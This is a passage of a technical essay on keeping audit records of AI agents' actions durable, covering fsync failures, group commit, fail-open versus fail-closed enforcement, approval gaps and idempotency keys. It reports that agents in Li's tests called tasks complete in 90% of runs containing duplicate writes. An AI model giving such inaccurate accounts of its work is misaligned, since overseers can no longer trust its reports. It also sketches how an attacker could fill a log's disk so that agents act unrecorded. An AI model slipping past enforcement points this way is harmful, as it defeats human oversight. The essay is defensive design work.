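A well-designed database makes this loss harder to notice. Chang and colleagues show that a database can safely lose recent transactions only if everything the surviving transactions depend on also survives. If record 812 raises a refund budget and record 813 allows a refund from it, a crash may erase record 813 or both, but not record 812 alone. PostgreSQL ensures this by recovering transactions in the order they committed, up to the last one it flushed, so the recovered log has no gap. A crude log file with flushing turned off might lose a block from the middle, but that would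 break the chain and raise an alarm.

The evidence becomes harder to interpret after the restart, when the next action gets the free number 812 and the chain grows past its old length. An auditor who only counts the records, or checks that number 812 exists, will find nothing wrong.

An auditor can detect the loss from a client's receipt if it includes the record's hash or the request's identifier as well as the record's number. The auditor asks the operator for the record that matches the receipt, and the new record 812 does not match. Beshane's receipts contain all three. The client has to keep its receipts on a different machine from the log, or one crash could destroy both. Somebody also has to compare the receipts with the log, for example after every restart.

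If a separate organisation holds the number and hash of the latest record, say record 818, an auditor can tell that records are missing when the log ends at 811 or its record 818 has a different hash. The auditor would know how many had disappeared but not what they contained.

Infrequent copies of the log's latest hash protect old records from tampering but would rarely reveal the kind of loss that Shaw produced. If the log sends out its latest hash once a minute and a crash erases the last 0.2 seconds of records, the chance that a copy was taken within those 0.2 seconds is about 1 in 300. Otherwise, the last copy is older than every lost record and still matches the shortened chain.

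The writer could instead send the latest hash out with every batch and wait for both the flush and the outside confirmation before replying. The two waits can overlap, so the extra delay is small if the outside copy is nearby. Every acknowledged record would then have outside evidence that it had existed.

These checks also help when an operator restores an old backup. Beshane's prototype accepts an older but valid copy of its whole directory, and the paper lists this as a case it does not defend against. Only evidence kept outside the directory, such as receipts or hashes, would show that the log had been rolled back.

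### When a flush fails

A decision point that waits for every flush can still lose records if a flush fails and the program mishandles the error. Under group commit, one failed flush means every record in the batch may be lost. Batches in Khan's busiest test averaged 116 entries, so a single error would affect about 116 agents.

Trying again seems the obvious response, and PostgreSQL did this for about 20 years. Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, describe how it destroyed a user's data. From time to time, PostgreSQL flushes the changes in its write-ahead log to the table files, then deletes the part of the log that it no longer needs. The user's loss happened like this:

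1. The drive failed to write some of the table data, and fsync returned an error.
2. Linux marked the data in memory as clean, meaning that it no longer needed writing.
3. PostgreSQL called fsync again. Linux found nothing left to write and returned success.
4. PostgreSQL deleted the log entries, which were the only durable copy of the changes.

An audit record stored this way could disappear minutes after the refund had gone out, even though it was durable when the agent acted.

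A message in *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*, a 2018 PostgreSQL developers' thread archived by Hackorum, explains why Linux drops data it fails to write. The lower layers have already retried before reporting an error, so writing the same data again is unlikely to work. Keeping all the failed data could also use up the machine's memory.

The result of retrying a failed flush depends on the operating system. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* page says that FreeBSD keeps the data marked as unwritten, so a second flush tries again and presumably fails again. Linux before version 4.13 could lose the error altogether. Newer versions report it more reliably, but usually only once, so a retry can still falsely report success.

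Rebello and colleagues tested three Linux file systems by making single writes fail. In one test, a program appended 4 kilobytes to a file, flushed it, waited 40 seconds and repeated this, much as a log would. All three file systems marked the failed data as clean. Two of them, ext4 and XFS, also kept the new data in memory, so a program that read the file back would see the record it had just failed to store. The record would disappear only when the operating system needed the memory or restarted, so reading a record back does not prove that it is durable.

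If the program continued after the error, its next append could succeed and leave a damaged block in the middle of the file. A hash chain would eventually reveal the damage, but perhaps not until a restart forced the verifier to read from the disk.

One mode of ext4 is a problem for group commit because it writes data to a journal first and copies it to its final place later. If the copying failed, the flush for that data had already succeeded, and the next flush returned the error. An error while flushing batch 8 might therefore come from batch 7, whose actions had already run, so the writer should check the whole log after any flush error.

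Rebello and colleagues tested Redis, LMDB, LevelDB, SQLite and PostgreSQL, and concluded that none had a sufficient strategy for handling these errors. Redis confirmed updates without checking whether fsync had succeeded. The tests used versions from around 2019, and some of the programs may have improved since. A poster on the OpenLDAP developers' list argued that the simulated failures were invalid for LMDB. That objection concerns cases where LMDB reported an error although the data was safe. Such an error would delay an agent but not let it act without a record.

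### Stopping after a failed flush

When a flush fails, PostgreSQL now stops the whole server and rebuilds its state from the write-ahead log. Its developers added this *fail-stop* response in version 12 and in updates to versions as old as 9.4. The MySQL and MongoDB developers made similar changes.

Beshane's prototype also stops after a failed append or flush. If it skipped the failed record and continued, the log would have a gap that the system would have to hide or reject on restart. To stop in the same way, a group-commit writer needs to withhold acknowledgement for every record in the batch and accept no new records until it has recovered.

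Restarting the decision point after a failed flush may not prevent an unrecorded action. Suppose the flush covering record 812 fails on ext4, and the decision point restarts while the machine stays on. It reads the log and finds record 812, because the operating system still has it in memory. When the agent repeats its request, the decision point matches the identifier and returns the recorded "allow", and the agent pays the refund. If the power then fails, record 812 is lost and the refund has no record.

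Rebello and colleagues recommend that programs recover only from what is on the disk. A decision point could do this by bypassing the operating system's cache when it reads the log. It could also copy every doubtful record to a new file, preferably on another drive, and flush that file before replying. Copying forces a fresh write, which calling fsync again does not.

A flush can also cover less data than the programmer expects. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) argues that if a program opens the same file twice, flushing through one handle isn't guaranteed to save data written through the other. PostgreSQL's developers had assumed that a successful flush covered the whole file. A group-commit writer can avoid this risk by using one handle for both writing and flushing.

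### When the drive reports a flush that never happened

A false success from the drive is worse, because no program on the machine can detect it. Tantor Labs' *Reliability*, from the manual of a database derived from PostgreSQL, warns that many solid-state drives do not obey flush commands by default. A power cut can also erase data from a disk controller's cache unless the cache has a working battery, and an old battery may fail without anyone noticing.

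The PostgreSQL wiki's *Reliable Writes* page lists hardware with known faults, including early Intel solid-state drives. On a virtual machine, the software that provides the virtual disk also has to pass each flush on to the physical disk.

Cloud storage may handle flushes more safely than a cheap local drive. The newsletter Bytes & B-Tree's says that the standard network disks from Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle them properly, and advises readers to check the documentation of any other provider. An operator who relies on the record-first rule for large payments probably needs stronger evidence than a newsletter.

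The direct way to test the drive's cache is to cut the power, since a normal restart of the operating system would not test it. For this, the manual recommends diskchecker.pl, a small program that uses a second machine to record each completed flush, much as Nightingale and colleagues did with xsyncfs.

If a drive fails the test, the operator can turn off its write cache, which makes every write slower, or buy a drive with power-loss protection. A copy on a second machine also helps, unless both machines lose power at the same time.

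### When the client stops waiting

Every client has a deadline, and a batch can fill too slowly to meet it. Suppose a writer flushes only when it has collected 100 records. At 2,000 records a second, a batch fills in 0.05 seconds. At night, when the rate falls to 20 a second, the first record in each batch waits about five seconds, but Oathpost's client waits only two seconds.

A fail-closed client then refuses the refund, but a fail-open client pays it while the record is still in the queue. If the flush succeeds three seconds later, the log will look normal even though the refund ran before it was recorded.

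Shaw measured what Oathpost's client did when answers were late or missing. Eight threads made 17,810 calls through the client library over 20 runs. In 15 of those runs, Shaw killed PostgreSQL, the decision point or Redis for part of the time. About half of the calls used the strict, fail-closed setting. The rest came from an "observing" role, which was set to fail-open and whose calls run even if the policy would deny them.

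None of the 9,163 strict calls ran without a recorded "allow", and the client refused 364 of them. All 8,647 observing calls ran. For 168 of them, the client received no decision in time and wrote a gap marker to its local file before continuing.

The main log also contained a decision for 65 of the 168 calls, all from runs in which Redis had crashed. The decision point waited up to a second for each Redis operation before giving up, so its decision took longer than the two seconds the client allowed. The client ran each call and recorded it as ungoverned, while the decision point recorded the same call as governed. Adding up the two kinds of record would count those 65 calls twice.

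A Redis failure caused these delays, but a slow batch would have the same effect. The gap marker makes the breach less serious, because it leaves a durable note of the call before the call runs. But the marker does not show that any policy allowed the call, so it is not the record that the rule requires.

Oathpost's documentation recommends fail-closed for roles that enforce a policy, but the default is fail-open, so an operator has to change it. A company that installs group commit correctly but keeps that default could go without enforcement during its busiest or quietest hours.

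The writer can prevent most of this by never waiting for a full batch. Flushing whenever the disk is free keeps the normal delay below about two flush times. That still leaves slow flushes and long queues, for which Shaw proposes two changes:

- The client sends its deadline with the request, and the decision point refuses the request if the deadline passes before it has committed the record.
- If the client gives up and runs the call, its gap marker refers to the decision it was waiting for, so that an auditor can match the two.

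Shaw tested neither change. With group commit, the writer would have to recheck the deadlines when it takes records from the queue, because a request can arrive in time and still expire before its flush ends. Even then, an unusually long flush could finish after the deadline. Only a fail-closed client guarantees that such a delay will not let the action run.

### One approval for many actions

A company could also reduce the number of records by approving a whole plan at once. If an agent proposes to "refund all customers affected by Monday's outage" and the log contains only a manager's approval of that plan, an auditor cannot tell which customers received money, how much each received, or whether the agent paid somebody twice. The record was durable before the first refund, but it does not identify the individual refunds requested, so it does not meet the definition of an audit record for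 any of them.

The amounts may not exist yet when the manager approves the plan, because the agent has to look up each customer's bill first. A mistake or hidden instruction in one of the bills could change what the agent does next.

Approving actions in groups causes another problem when a language model requests several at once. Khan tested what happens when one action needs a person's approval and another does not, using small programs without a language model to isolate the framework's behaviour. Five of the six agent frameworks could pause an action for approval before it ran: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the other action ran while the person was still deciding, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop it.

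Khan then ran the frameworks with real models, and the problem occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It occurred every time a model asked for the two actions together. It did not occur in the more natural customer service tasks of τ-bench, where models made their changes one at a time. The problem may be rare in everyday use, but a person who believes that a pause stops the whole plan would have no warning when it occurs.

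Resuming a paused plan can also repeat actions. Both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action before the pause ran twice. A log with one approval for the whole step would look the same whether the customer received 450 dollars once or twice.

The fix is to separate the approval from the records. A manager can approve a hundred refunds with one click, as long as the log then contains a hundred entries, each with its own identifier and exact arguments. The enforcement point compares every call with its entry and uses each entry only once. Khan's SoundGate identifies each action by its run and an idempotency key, and does not release the same pair twice. The extra entries reduce throughput only slightly, because one flush can cover them all.

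If the system flushes only the Merkle root of a hundred records and keeps the records themselves in memory, a crash leaves a single hash. That hash proves that some particular set of records existed, but nobody can recover the customers or amounts from it. Beshane's prototype avoids this by building its trees only from records that are already in the log.

### One reply for a partly stored batch

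A batch can also be partly stored. Suppose the writer sends records 701 to 800 to the disk, and the disk fills up after record 760. If the program checks only that the write returned, and not how much was stored, it may confirm all one hundred records and release forty actions without a record. Similarly, a log service that accepts records in bulk may return an overall success and a list of the records it rejected, and a carelessly written client may ignore the list.

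Splitting a batch over several files creates a similar risk. If odd-numbered records go to one file and even-numbered ones to another, flushing the first file may make record 813 durable while record 812 is still in memory. The durable end of the log is then 811, because D counts only an unbroken run. Action 813 has a durable record, but a crash would leave a gap in the chain just before it, and a recovery program might discard record 813 as well. Beshane's prototype, for example, rejects a log with any missing number when it restarts.

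The writer can avoid both problems by reporting a position instead of "success". It finds the highest n such that every record up to n is durable, and releases action i only if i ≤ n. In the full-disk example, it flushes what it has written, releases the actions up to 760 and blocks the other 40.

The writer can instead put the whole batch in one database transaction, which stores either all the records or none. A single reply is then correct for the whole batch, but one faulty record causes the database to reject all one hundred.

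A power cut can also leave a single record partly written. Drives write in sectors, commonly of 512 bytes, and according to the Tantor Labs manual, a power failure during a larger write can leave only some of its sectors on the disk. PostgreSQL and its derivatives therefore store a checksum with every record in the write-ahead log, so that the database can detect and ignore an incomplete record when it restarts.

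### Which techniques keep the rule

The tests in the table all need evidence from outside the log, such as the clients' receipts or the payment provider's own records.

| Technique | Keeps the rule? | Condition | Test that would expose a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group commit | Yes | The reply follows a successful flush that covers the record | Cut the power under load and compare the clients' receipts with the log |
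| Pipelining | Yes | Every outside action waits for its own record and those it relies on | Delay the flush and check that no request reaches the payment provider |
| Pause before each flush (commit_delay) | Yes | Callers still wait for the flush, and clients that miss the deadline refuse the action | Run at very low load and look for actions that started without a reply |
| Asynchronous commit | No | Safe only if the decision point waits for a later flush before it replies | Kill the database under load and look for acknowledged records that are missing |
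| Repeating a failed flush | No | Safe only if the writer writes the data again before flushing | Make one write fail, restart the machine and read the log from the disk |
| Drive that confirms flushes early | No | Safe only if the drive's cache keeps its data without power | Run diskchecker.pl and pull the plug |
| Fail-open after a timeout | No | A gap marker records the call but not a decision | Delay the log beyond the client's deadline and count the actions that ran |
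| One approval for a batch | Only with separate entries | Each entry has the exact arguments and works once | After approval, change an amount and repeat a call; the enforcement point should refuse both |
| One reply for a batch | Only if the whole batch is durable | The writer checks every record or uses one transaction | Fill the disk partway through a batch and compare the replies with the log |
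| Flushing only a Merkle root | No | Safe only if the records under the root are durable too | Crash the system after the root's flush and try to recover every record |

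## Records of actions that may never have run

A log that passes all these tests can still contain an "allow" entry for a refund that a crash prevented, which is an error the record-first rule permits.

The flush happens on the company's machine and the payment on the provider's, so some time always passes between them. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for companies' agents, lists five intervals in which a crash can interrupt an action. For the refund, the crash could come:

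1. after the system claims the action but before it obtains a credential for the payment provider;
2. after it obtains the credential but before it authorises sending the request;
3. after it authorises sending but before it contacts the provider;
4. after it contacts the provider but before it receives a valid reply;
5. after it receives the reply but before it stores it.

The customer has received no money in the first two cases and may have received 450 dollars in the fourth. In the fifth, the provider has determined the outcome, but its reply was held only in memory. A log that contains only the "allow" is the same in all five cases.

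### Why the two steps cannot become one

Extra messages between the two machines would not remove the gap. Suppose some exchange guaranteed that either the company stored the record and the provider paid, or neither happened. The network can lose any message, including the last, and the sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. The sender must therefore act the same way in both cases, and so must the receiver, or the two would disagree whenever the message was lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument, so is the one before it. Repeating the argument removes every message, and two machines that exchange no messages cannot coordinate.

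The limit also applies between the decision point and its client. Shaw notes that no protocol can combine "committed" and "the client knows" into one step over an unreliable connection.

Databases on separate machines handle this problem with *two-phase commit*. Each database first guarantees that it can complete its part, then waits for the instruction to proceed. If it crashes while waiting, it requests the instruction again after restarting, so the outcome is only temporarily unknown. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that outside tools do not take part in such a protocol. If a payment provider cannot hold a refund for confirmation, recognise a repeated request or report what happened to an earlier one, there is no way to resolve an unknown outcome.

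### Decisions that arrived late or not at all

Across the 70 runs of Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests got no answer although the log contained a decision for them, and one request was refused although the log contained an "allow". Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those that clients received, arrived after the two seconds that Oathpost's client library waits.

| Fault | Recorded but never answered | Recorded and answered late |
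|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Database shut down or killed | 0 | 434 |
| Database frozen or cut off | 78 | 532 |
| Database slowed | 205 | 567 |
| Decision point killed | 4 | 833 |
| Redis killed or frozen | 0 | 2,182 |
| Storage full, or policy engine killed or frozen | 0 | 0 |

The refused request arrived 43 ms after Shaw issued the command to kill the database. The database durably saved the record but stopped before confirming it, so the decision point reported that it could not record the decision. After the restart, the log contained an "allow" for a call that a fail-closed client would not have run.

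The load generator in these tests only requested decisions and ran no actions, and a fail-open client would have run the late calls, so the total is not a count of refunds that never happened. Nearly half of the late decisions came from the Redis faults, when the decision point mainly answered calls from the observing role, which run anyway. In Shaw's separate test of the client library, only one of the 364 refused strict calls had an "allow" in the log.

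Shaw's proposal to send the client's deadline with each request should prevent many of the late records, but it would not help when the network loses an answer.

### What an auditor may infer

An auditor has to read each entry together with the role's settings, since a "deny" does not stop an observing role's call.

| In the log | What the auditor may conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
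| "Allow" | The decision point permitted this call under the stated policy | Whether the client got the answer and whether the refund went out |
| "Deny", enforcing role | The policy refused the call | Whether the agent reached the provider by another route |
| "Deny", observing role | The policy would have refused the call | Whether the call succeeded when the client ran it |
| "Allow", with a gap marker in the client's file | The client ran the call without waiting for the decision | Whether the call succeeded |
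| Nothing | A fail-closed client did not run the call | Whether the log has lost its newest records |

Recording decisions can be a deliberate choice. *Decision Records* (2026), an individual IETF draft, argues for it because a decision exists whether or not an action follows. These records help an auditor check whether the company applied its refund policy, but checking how much the company paid out requires the payment provider's records or a second entry in the log.

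### An intent before, an outcome after

The enforcement point writes the second entry, an *outcome record*, when the provider replies. The entry from before the action serves as an *intent record*. If the log has an intent but no outcome, the intent is open, and somebody has to find out what happened.

Sharif's draft format supports records from before and after an action, and both can be labelled "success". The label means that the system authorised the action if the record came before it, and that the action worked if the record came after. An auditor who adds up "success" entries without separating the two kinds would count each completed refund twice and include refunds that never went out.

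The writer must flush the intent before the action starts, but it can leave the outcome in memory until a later flush. If a crash erases the intent of a refund that has already gone out, the log may have no trace of the refund. A lost outcome can still be detected, because the flushed intent remains and a search for open intents will find it.

This delay adds little work after a crash. If agents start r actions a second, each action takes d seconds on average, and outcomes wait up to u seconds for a flush, a crash leaves at most about

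open intents = r × (d + u)

A thousand coding agents make about 42 calls a second. If each call takes one second and outcomes wait up to 0.2 seconds to be flushed, a crash leaves about 50 intents without a recorded outcome. About 42 of them belong to calls that were still running, so flushing every outcome immediately would avoid only about eight investigations.

In a single ordered log, the outcome often needs no separate flush. When an agent finishes one refund and requests another, the first outcome comes before the second intent in the log, so the flush for the second intent covers both. By the time the second refund starts, a crash can no longer erase the first outcome.

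A writer that discards outcomes when its queue is full, instead of delaying them, would leave intents open every day, and people would soon stop investigating them. If the provider has no way to look up past requests, an operator may want to flush outcomes promptly, because each lost outcome could be hard to reconstruct.

At a minimum, the scheme writes two records per action and makes the action wait for one flush. With the group-commit figures used earlier, a log limited to 50,000 records a second could support 25,000 actions a second. The halving would matter more for Oathpost, where a second 13 ms append would lower the ceiling from 77 actions a second to about 38. If Oathpost wrote outcomes in large batches, they could share the flush and the trips to the database, but each outcome would still need about 6 ms of other work under the lock, so the ceiling would be about 53 actions a second.

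Some designs write more, such as the outbox in Janus with its separate release entry.

### Closing an open intent

Suppose the system restarts and finds an open intent for the 450-dollar refund. Trofimov and Novikov describe three ways to act without knowing the outcome, each with its own risk:

- Sending the refund again may pay the customer twice.
- Marking it as complete may leave the customer unpaid.
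- Reversing it may take back 450 dollars that the customer never received.

The system can also wait for an operator to decide what to do. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), a run stops if an unresolved call could have changed something outside the system. If the operator abandons the old attempts and allows retries, a crash can cause as many repeated actions as there were calls in progress.

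An *idempotency key* makes a retry safe if the provider supports it. The enforcement point sends the key, a unique identifier, with the refund request, and the provider stores it with the result. A retry with the same key completes the refund if the first request never arrived. Otherwise, the provider returns the first result without paying again.

*Reconciliation* means asking the provider what happened. Finding a matching refund closes the intent, but finding none does not prove that the request failed, because the request may still be in transit. KedgeFlow therefore changes an "unknown" outcome to "committed" only when it finds a matching result at the target.

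*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking before a retry cannot prevent every duplicate. A payment request may be lost or only delayed, and until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. A system that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the customer will be paid twice. Waiting before the retry prevents this only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay.

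Li tested this in a sandbox of six simulated services, with nine models and 25,930 runs. When a write had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. Offering a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested.

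Waiting worked less well than using keys when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. A policy that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs exactly right and averaged 50 simulated minutes per run. With keys and a wrapper that attached them automatically, 94% of runs were exactly right and the average was 1.5 simulated minutes.

Li also found that agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. The outcome record should therefore come from the provider's reply, including its transaction number, not from the agent's report.

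### Where the key comes from

A key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it. In Li's tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries that used a new key caused duplicates, and one of those keys was the old one with "-retry1" added. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused duplicates.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the action itself:

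k = hash( agent, action type, contents, time bucket )

A time bucket is a fixed interval, such as one minute. If a system restarts and recomputes the key in a later minute, the key will be different, and the provider will treat the retry as a new refund. Two genuine refunds with identical contents in the same minute would get the same key, so the provider would pay only one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that matching actions by content can suppress legitimate repeats, and that identifiers supplied by the model are also unreliable.

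The control layer can avoid both problems by generating one random key for each intended action and storing it in the intent record. The layer flushes that record before the refund runs, so a retry after a crash can use the same key.

Many tools may not accept a key. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through public Model Context Protocol servers. The protocol's standard labels can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they have no field for a key or for a way to look up a result. A tool can still provide either in its own format. Arslan's outbox stores a key for each action, but its proxy does not pass the key to the tool server, so a server that crashes while receiving an action may get it twice.

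### A retry that creates a second record

Oathpost's client also sends a key to the decision point, so that a repeated request gets the stored decision instead of a new one. By reading the code, Shaw found a case in which this fails:

1. The database stores the "allow" for the refund but crashes before confirming it.
2. The decision point tells the client that it could not record the decision, and releases the key.
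3. The database restarts, and the client repeats the request with the same key.
4. The decision point finds no stored answer, evaluates the refund again and writes a second "allow" under a new record identifier.

The log now has two permissions for one refund. The check for duplicate records does not detect this, because it compares record identifiers and the second record has a new one. Shaw never observed such a double record, but the first two steps did occur in the one request that was recorded but refused.

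Shaw proposes fixing this by storing the completed key in the same transaction as the audit record, so that a crash preserves both or neither. This requires one more statement while the lock is held. If that statement adds a round trip of 1.1 ms, Oathpost's maximum throughput falls from 77 records a second to about 71.

### Preventing repeats is not the same as recovering

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested keys and reconciliation separately. Xu built an agent runtime in four configurations. The first, and simplest, was fail-open. The second was fail-closed but kept no durable record, and the third added durable authorisation and an ordinary log. The fourth, the full runtime, also reserved each action before sending it, used keys that the target checked, reconciled after crashes and sealed its evidence against tampering.

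Xu captured 96 model responses and replayed them under ten classes of fault, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The actions added an alert, updated a ticket or changed the status of a case. A separate database at the target recorded what had actually happened. The following counts were the same on both platforms:

| Test | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler configuration |
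| Outcome still ambiguous after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the action ledger |

Switching off reconciliation caused no repeated effects, since the keys still worked. But for each of the 100 interrupted actions, the runtime could not determine whether it had happened. In the refund case, the customer would not be paid twice, but the company's log would still have an open intent.

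When Xu forced evidence writes to fail in the full runtime, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The runtime stores this evidence after the target has acted and will not mark an action complete without it. The unfinished entries remained in its ledger, where an operator could find them.

These results come from one runtime and a target that Xu controlled. The trials reused 24 constructed cases, so the large counts do not represent hundreds of independent situations. The results are good evidence of what each mechanism does, but not of how often such failures would happen in a real company.

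On Linux, the configurations reached these speeds in trials without faults:

| Configuration | Operations per second | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 319 | 3.1 ms |
| Fail-closed, no durable record | 319 | 3.1 ms |
| Durable authorisation and ordinary log | 163 | 6.1 ms |
| Full runtime | 42 | 23.8 ms |

Refusing unauthorised actions had no measurable effect on throughput. The full runtime was more than seven times slower than the fail-open one, but it added several mechanisms at once, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to logging alone. Compared with the fail-open runtime, it used a median of four more database transactions and about 10 kilobytes more storage per action. Xu did not time the components separately and lists storage, scheduling and the measuring code among the other possible causes.

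A rough calculation also suggests that the number of transactions explains only part of the slowdown. The third configuration used about one more transaction than fail-open and took 3 ms longer. At 3 ms each, the three further transactions in the full runtime would add 9 ms, about half of the remaining 17.7 ms.

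## When the log is unavailable: refuse, drop or replicate

An operator who accepts these delays must still decide what happens to an action when the log cannot accept its record. The enforcement point can refuse the action, run it without the record, or hold it until the log is available again. The operator can also keep the log on several machines to make outages rarer.

### Forty-three minutes a month

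A log that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Under the record-first rule, every agent that depends on the log stops for those minutes, even if the model, the payment provider and everything else are working.

A decision usually depends on more than the log. If it needs k components that fail independently, with availabilities A1 to Ak, the decision point can answer for this fraction of the time:

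A = A1 × A2 × … × Ak

In Oathpost, a call under a fail-closed role needs the decision point, PostgreSQL, Redis and the policy engine. If each is available 99.9% of the time, all four are available together about 99.6% of the time, so the agents stop for nearly three hours a month.

The record-first rule causes only part of that. Oathpost's PostgreSQL database also holds the list of tools, the operators' stop flags and the pending approvals, so the decision point would need the database to check a call even if it wrote no record. In Shaw's tests, the full disk was the only fault that affected just the record. Oathpost refused 1,836 requests because of it, and a system that treated the record as optional could have allowed them.

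Overload can have the same effect as an outage. Each Oathpost worker handles at most 64 decision requests at once and immediately refuses any more. A fail-closed client treats a refusal like a crash, so agents can lose minutes under heavy load even though no component has failed.

After Shaw removed a fault, Oathpost typically took about one second, and never more than five, to resume deciding at least 90% of requests. The length of a real outage would therefore depend mostly on how quickly people find and fix its cause.

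### Weighing a refusal against a missing record

A thousand coding agents, each calling a tool every 24 seconds, make about 108,000 calls during a 43-minute log outage. None of these calls runs on time if the enforcement point fails closed, and all of them run without the usual record if it fails open.

For one type of action, let D be the average cost of refusing or delaying it, p the chance that somebody later needs its record, and H the loss if the record is missing. Refusing is then cheaper if

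D < p × H

Suppose delaying a $450 refund costs $1 in staff time, one refund in 100 leads to a dispute, and the company loses the full $450 if it has no record of the disputed refund. Running a refund unrecorded then costs $4.50 on average, more than the $1 for delaying it, so the company should refuse. A dispute over a delivery-date lookup is so unlikely that refusing the lookup would make little sense.

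The calculation is wrong if someone can cause the outage on purpose. Under fail-open, an attacker could fill the log's disk and then trick an agent into making payments that leave no ordinary record. Somebody is far more likely to need those records than the records from a normal day. Under fail-closed, the same attacker could stop the company's agents, which is also harmful but much harder to overlook.

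### The case for letting actions run

In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe PayPal's gateway to language models, which serves more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, including live voice support. They write that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage". Telemetry is data about how a system is running, such as response times and usage counts. If the gateway stopped whenever it could not collect this data, it could cut off a customer's support call.

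*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. The system records an agent's run so that developers can replay it and auditors can inspect it. By default, it notes its own errors and lets the agent continue. According to an earlier paper on the system, quoted by Arslan, recording "must never stall or fail the agent". An optional strict mode refuses overlapping recordings but does not make actions wait for their records.

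This is a reasonable choice for NovaFabric, which observes live actions but does not decide whether they may run. Developers would probably remove a recorder that kept interrupting their agents, and would then have no records. Liu and Ni, in an individual IETF draft that Shaw cites, also recommend that hooks which only observe generally fail open.

### The case for refusing

Khan argues that in SoundGate, actions should not run while the gate is down, because an outage would then become a way around the gate. When an action can't be undone, a pause does less harm than a mistake.

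SoundGate's client followed this policy in a short test. It refused an action when the gate had never been started, and again after Khan killed the gate during a session.

Khan also borrows an argument from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as machine guards. Even if accidents are rare, engineers justify a guard when an accident would be severe and the guard costs little. The second part of that argument is weaker here because SoundGate, which adds only milliseconds while it works, would stop every consequential action behind it during a 43-minute outage.

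Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the records. PayPal's telemetry describes requests that another component has already authorised, so losing some of it might make a usage report wrong. SoundGate needs its log to recognise repeated calls, so if an entry is lost, a customer could be paid twice. The audit record for a refund is in between, because the payment works without it but the company cannot show who authorised the payment.

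### Strict about permission, relaxed about records

A system can refuse every unauthorised action and still let authorised ones run unrecorded. PayPal's gateway rejects a request if its policy service is down or a required check for sensitive data cannot finish, but it continues if the metrics service fails. Shaw describes Uchibeke's authorisation layer, which fails closed, blocking an action if it cannot reach a decision, but writes the audit record after returning the decision. A buyer of a product described as "fail-closed" should therefore ask whether the action also waits for its record.

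PayPal's first method of recording usage lost data silently. The gateway put each event in an in-memory queue and sent it on later. It lost events when the queue was full, retries ran out, a server shut down, or a client disconnected before the end of a response. These were usage records, and no action waited for them to be written, but an audit queue built the same way would lose records in the same ways.

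Sasidharan and colleagues replaced the queue with the access log of Envoy, the proxy that all requests pass through. Envoy writes an entry for every request, including those that are interrupted, rejected or received while the policy service is down. A separate program on the same server forwards the entries to a data warehouse. The team ran both methods side by side for a time to compare the results.

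The new log can still lose up to a few seconds of entries. A proxy crash can erase those received since the last flush, and a server failure can erase those not yet forwarded. If one proxy handled 1,000 requests a second and flushed every three seconds, a crash could erase up to 3,000 entries. That may be acceptable for usage statistics, but it would break the record-first rule.

Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* documents similar choices in Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents. Audit logging is on by default, but an operator can switch it off for any component. That component still enforces its access rules but records nothing. When logging is on, Agent Mesh records a tool call after it returns, so a crash during a payment could leave no record of the outcome.

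Agent Mesh also logs each decision to allow or deny a tool call. It logs denials at the "warning" level and approvals at the "debug" level, which many companies filter out in production, so their logs would keep only the denials. The records never include a tool's arguments. This protects customers' data, but the log would not show the 450 dollars. Solace leaves storage and retention to whatever log service the operator connects and states no rule for a failed write.

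### Servers, workflow engines and tracing

Ordinary server software has offered these choices for years. The table shows its long-standing behaviour, but defaults can change between versions, so operators should check the version they run. Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of machines, Vault stores passwords and keys, and OpenTelemetry collects traces, which are timed records of a program's steps.

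| Software | Usual behaviour | If it cannot store the record |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, audit log in a file | Waits for each write ("blocking") | Continues; "blocking-strict" rejects a request if its first audit event fails |
| Kubernetes, audit log sent to another service | Sends events in batches | Drops events when the buffer is full |
| Vault | No audit log until an operator enables one | Refuses requests unless at least one audit log accepts the entry |
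| SQL Server Audit | May delay a record by up to a second | Continues; it can instead fail the operation or shut down the server |
| Linux audit system | Reports the problem and continues | Can instead halt the machine |
| Open Policy Agent decision logs | Holds events in memory and uploads them periodically | Drops the oldest events when the buffer is full |
| OpenTelemetry batch processor | Queues up to 2,048 entries | Drops new entries when the queue is full |

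If exports stopped, a process producing 42 trace entries a second would fill the OpenTelemetry queue in about 49 seconds. It would then lose all new entries until exports resumed, and a crash would also erase the queue. Many agent toolkits export traces in the background this way. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, has traced runs by default and sent the traces from a background thread, so a failed export would not stop an agent's action, such as a payment.

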